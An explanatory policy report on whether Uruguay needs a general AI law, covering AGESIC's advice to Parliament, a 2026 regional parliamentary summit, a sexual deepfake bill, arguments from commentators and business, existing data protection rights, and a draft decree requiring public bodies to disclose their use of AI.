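AGESIC has also tested access to public services through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, according to la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026). The decree does not require public bodies to use the scheme for trials that existing rules already permit. Uruguay has few binding rules specific to AI, so many projects may have no requirement that needs relaxing, and for them a two-stage approval would mostly add paperwork.

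## Should Uruguay have a general AI law?

Three years after Law 20.212, Uruguay still has no general AI law, meaning a single statute that sets duties for AI systems across the economy and the state. The best-known example, the European Union's AI Act, bans a few uses and puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Uruguay could instead write rules for particular sectors, amend existing statutes where AI exposes a gap, or make more use of the laws it has.

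### The 2024 report to Parliament

Article 74 required AGESIC to advise Parliament on regulating AI by statute, but did not specify what kind of statute. AGESIC delivered the resulting report in June 2024 and lists it on its AI and data page as *Recomendaciones para una regulación de la IA* (recommendations for regulating AI). The entry does not show whether the agency favoured a general law, sector rules or amendments to existing laws.

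AGESIC's later National AI Strategy gives some clues about the agency's preferences, but it is only weak evidence of what the agency had recommended in June. Parliament could act on the strategy's plans, from rules for the creative industries to the supervision of AI, field by field without a general law, but a general law wouldn't rule any of them out.

In the preamble to the 2025 testing decree, the Presidencia de Uruguay treated Article 74 as setting criteria for a possible future regulation of AI, but did not commit to one. The decree also defines an AI system in terms close to the OECD's, which would give anyone drafting a law a starting point.

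### What Parliament has done

In June 1985 Jorge Grünberg, now rector of Universidad ORT Uruguay, told a special parliamentary committee on information technology and future studies that Uruguay could develop AI. The university's *Interviews and Press Coverage* lists an April 2025 article in which the weekly Búsqueda recalled the occasion and said that AI still lacked proper regulation.

That committee's present-day counterpart is the Special Committee on Futures (*Comisión Especial de Futuros*). ParlAmericas (2025), a network of legislatures in the Americas, says the committee builds capacity and works on topics such as AI and democracy. The Uruguayan legislator Rodrigo Goñi argued for such committees in a speech to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which published it. He warned of existential risks from new technologies, especially artificial general intelligence, and urged parliaments to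 act on their commitments.

On 24 March 2026 the Chamber of Representatives hosted a regional summit on digital governance. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Anticipating the Digital Future*, the event drew on the futures committee's work. Legislators from nine countries, including Uruguay, issued a Montevideo Declaration, reproduced in the Internet Governance Forum's *4th Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026). The declaration creates a platform for parliaments in the region to exchange experience and train legislators, but does not commit any country to an AI law. The summit's separate recommendations favour flexible rules based on risk rather than the technology used.

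Parliaments could also describe their own initiatives in an annex, which has eight entries, none of them from Uruguay. One of the two Costa Rican entries, Bill 24.484, shows what a general law might look like. It would give people the right to know about automated decisions that affect them, to ask for human intervention, and to contest the result. High-risk systems would face assessments, audits and possibly prior authorisation, while other systems would have lighter duties. A lead authority would coordinate the public bodies involved.

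A Salvadoran legislator told the summit that laws also need institutions, budgets and people able to carry them out. El Salvador has created a national AI agency. Uruguayan legislators could not create one without the executive's support, because the constitution limits the creation of public posts.

Uruguay's regional commitments do not settle the form of regulation either. The Parlamento del MERCOSUR's recommendation *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) calls on states to legislate for transparency, privacy and human supervision that cannot be delegated, and to set up regulatory authorities. It cites a 2023 declaration on human rights principles for AI by the human rights ministers of Mercosur's member states, including Uruguay. The recommendation is more specific than most texts of this kind, but it does not bind Uruguay.

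### The bill on sexual deepfakes

Parliament has come closer to legislating on a much narrower matter, fake sexual images. Article 92 of Law 19.580, the 2017 law on violence against women, covers people who spread intimate images of someone without consent, but it was written with real images in mind. In 2025, Gabriel Gurméndez proposed a bill that would make small changes to existing law so that it also covers fake sexual images, including those made with AI. Vamos Uruguay, a group within the Partido Colorado, published the bill.

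The deputies have passed a bill on the subject, though it isn't clear whether it was his. The Senate was due to vote on it on 13 May 2026. *Parlamento estudia penas por deepfakes sexuales* (Díaz, 2026) reported that the bill went back to committee after ALAI, an association of internet companies, asked to give its views. In late June the committee was still studying it. AGESIC supported the bill, while Inmujeres, the national women's institute, wanted a broader approach.

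The URCDP is also one of 61 signatories of a joint statement on AI-generated images and privacy, according to Marcasur's *Uruguay Signs International AI Privacy Warning Over Non-Consensual Intimate Deepfakes* (2026). The statement is a warning from regulators and does not create a criminal offence in Uruguay.

The main drawback of amending the law piece by piece is that every gap needs its own bill and any of them can stall, as the bill's progress shows. But a general AI law might not have helped here, because a criminal offence needs its own definition in statute, and a law made up of duties for developers and users would have left Article 92 unchanged.

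### Regulating before the systems are in place

In *Inteligencia artificial*, a column for la diaria, Pablo da Rocha (2026) argues for a general AI law. He writes that discussion usually begins with the promise of AI and leaves its limits for later, when the technology is already part of how people work and difficult to remove. Regulation then becomes a negotiation over practices already in place. He therefore argues that Uruguay should first decide which uses it accepts and which decisions it will not hand over to private suppliers.

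Da Rocha would place the duties on those who develop, sell, buy and implement AI systems, because people decide to use software to monitor workers or assign their shifts. A company that uses a system to measure productivity or make decisions about people should answer for the results, and should not be able to use the system's opacity as an excuse.

He proposes a framework law that would draw on foreign models without copying any of them whole. It would define responsibilities, procedures, rights and prohibitions, with separate guides for fields such as health, education, employment and finance. It would take its binding minimum of rights from Europe's example and its institutional flexibility from Japan's. Japan's 2025 AI law mostly organises government policy and sets no penalties, so the enforceable part of his proposal is the European one.

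There is evidence for his point about timing. The Pulitzer Center's *Tech Anxiety* (2026), which describes an investigation by the Uruguayan newsroom Amenaza Roboto, reports that dozens of Uruguayan public institutions are developing or using AI systems. Law 18.331 protects personal data and AGESIC has published guidance on algorithmic transparency, so *Tech Anxiety* goes too far in saying that this expansion is taking place without an AI law, ethical safeguards or oversight. But the guidance is optional, and the Pulitzer Center's point about the lack of mechanisms for evaluating AI systems and enforcing responsible use is better supported.

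His argument about dependence is harder to assess. The eight projects that Barrios counted at the Microsoft-backed AI for Good laboratory may be the start of dependence on a supplier, but they do not make a state dependent. A framework law would not necessarily prevent dependence, because a ministry can follow every rule on responsibility and prohibited uses and still be unable to leave its supplier. Contracts that let ministries take their data elsewhere would help more, and the government could require them through the AI procurement policy promised in the strategy, without waiting for Parliament.

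The academics González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) have a different worry about general laws. In *Gobernanza global de la IA*, a survey of regulation for a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, they argue that rules based on risk categories tend to put human rights second. For example, a law might class tenant-screening software as low-risk and therefore require no explanation of its results, even though a family it wrongly rejects loses a home. Da Rocha's minimum of rights could meet this objection if it applied to systems in every risk category.

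### The cost to investors

In the El País column *El riesgo de frenar la IA*, the economist Ignacio Munyo (2026) warns against slowing AI down. He argues that the last thing Uruguay needs is to add to the barriers investors already face there.

Business representatives had made this argument in more detail at the March summit. According to the Internet Governance Forum's record, they warned of "over-anticipation", meaning writing rules for problems that may never arise. They thought the danger was greatest in small, export-oriented economies, whose companies compete with foreign firms under looser rules. Speakers in a later session added that compliance costs are hardest on small firms, and that Latin America should not import regulatory models that had proved expensive without achieving their aims.

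This is a good argument against some kinds of general law. If every supplier of a high-risk system had to pay for an outside audit, a software company with ten employees could pay about as much as a bank. The argument is weaker against a law that makes companies responsible for how they use AI and gives people a way to contest the results. Some exporters would notice little difference, because they must comply with the European Union's rules anyway to sell AI systems there.

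Investors also don't always prefer fewer rules. The business representatives at the summit asked for legal certainty. A company that doesn't know who would be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool may well put off buying one, and a short law could settle the question.

Companies can also regulate themselves. *Uruguay a la vanguardia de una gobernanza ética de la IA* (Balsa, 2026) reported that a business council for AI ethics, promoted by UNESCO, was launching in May 2026. A council can agree on standards faster than Parliament can pass a bill, but it can't give employees of member companies a right to enforce them.

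### How far existing law goes

Law 18.331 already gives people part of what da Rocha wants. Under Article 16, people have the right not to be subject to a decision with legal effects that significantly affects them if it is based on data processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality, such as job performance, credit or conduct. They can challenge such an assessment by a public body or a company when data processing is its only basis, and they can find out the criteria and the program used. A worker dismissed solely because software scored her as unproductive could try to use Article 16.

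One advantage of relying on this law is that it already has a regulator. Another is that it does not depend on any particular technology. Speakers at the summit recommended this approach because laws written for a specific technology soon become obsolete.

Data protection law also has fairly clear gaps. The worker has to find out that software was involved before she can challenge the decision, and if a manager added reasons of his own, the company could argue that data processing was not the only basis for it. Software that controls a water treatment plant may use no personal data. As da Rocha points out, the problem goes beyond data protection. A shift-planning system could handle every employee's data lawfully and still produce intolerable schedules. Labour law might deal with the schedules, but it would probably apply to the employer and not the company that designed the system.

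A new statute would therefore add most if it required disclosure, covered systems that use no personal data, and divided responsibility between suppliers and users. Writing this statute would be a much smaller task than writing a Uruguayan version of the European act, and it would avoid many of the costs that worry Munyo. Enforcement would still be difficult, because the URCDP knows data protection but would need new powers, and probably more staff, to supervise systems such as a water plant's control software.

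### The president's position and the draft decree

At an event on AI in New York on 22 September 2026, President Yamandú Orsi said he wanted regulation that protects rights, according to la diaria's *Orsi participó en evento sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). He also proposed Uruguay as a trusted regional hub for developing, testing and scaling up AI solutions. The two aims are compatible, since the people on whom companies test their products need a reason to trust the hub. But his statement did not commit him to a general law, because the government can also regulate by decree.

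Two months later his government was preparing a decree that would cover only the state's own use of AI. One main provision of the draft would require public bodies to disclose when they use AI, according to Caras y Caretas' *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial*. Under the other, AGESIC would open specific channels for queries and complaints about AI in the state, as Magni (2026) reported in El País' *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial*.

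Disclosure would make the existing right under Article 16 more useful. Someone who learns that software helped to reject their benefit claim knows what to ask about, and the complaints channel gives them somewhere to ask. But if public bodies had to disclose only fully automated decisions, they could avoid the duty by having an official approve each result. The complaints channel would also be weak if AGESIC could pass complaints on but not require an answer. And because AGESIC promotes AI in the state, it could have to handle complaints about systems it had encouraged other bodies to adopt.

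Another difficulty is that the decree might not bind every public body. The executive can give orders to its ministries, but the Constitution gives autonomy to the state banks, the social security bank and the public university, among others, so the executive might only be able to invite some of them to follow the rules. Several of these bodies make important decisions about people, such as who gets a mortgage or a pension.

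Press reports from late November differ on how close the decree was to adoption. On 24 November, Magni reported that Orsi would sign it. The next day, after AGESIC's annual event, la diaria reported that the agency was still working on a proposal it planned to send to the executive. Both reports can be right, since a president can decide to sign a text before formally receiving it. No signed version has been found, so the decree is best treated as a draft without legal force.

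Even once signed, it would not extend to private companies. Under Article 10 of the Constitution, nobody has to do what the law does not command, so the executive could not impose general AI duties on companies by decree without a statute that authorizes them. Article 74 of Law 20.212 does not authorize them, and only Parliament can pass a statute that does.
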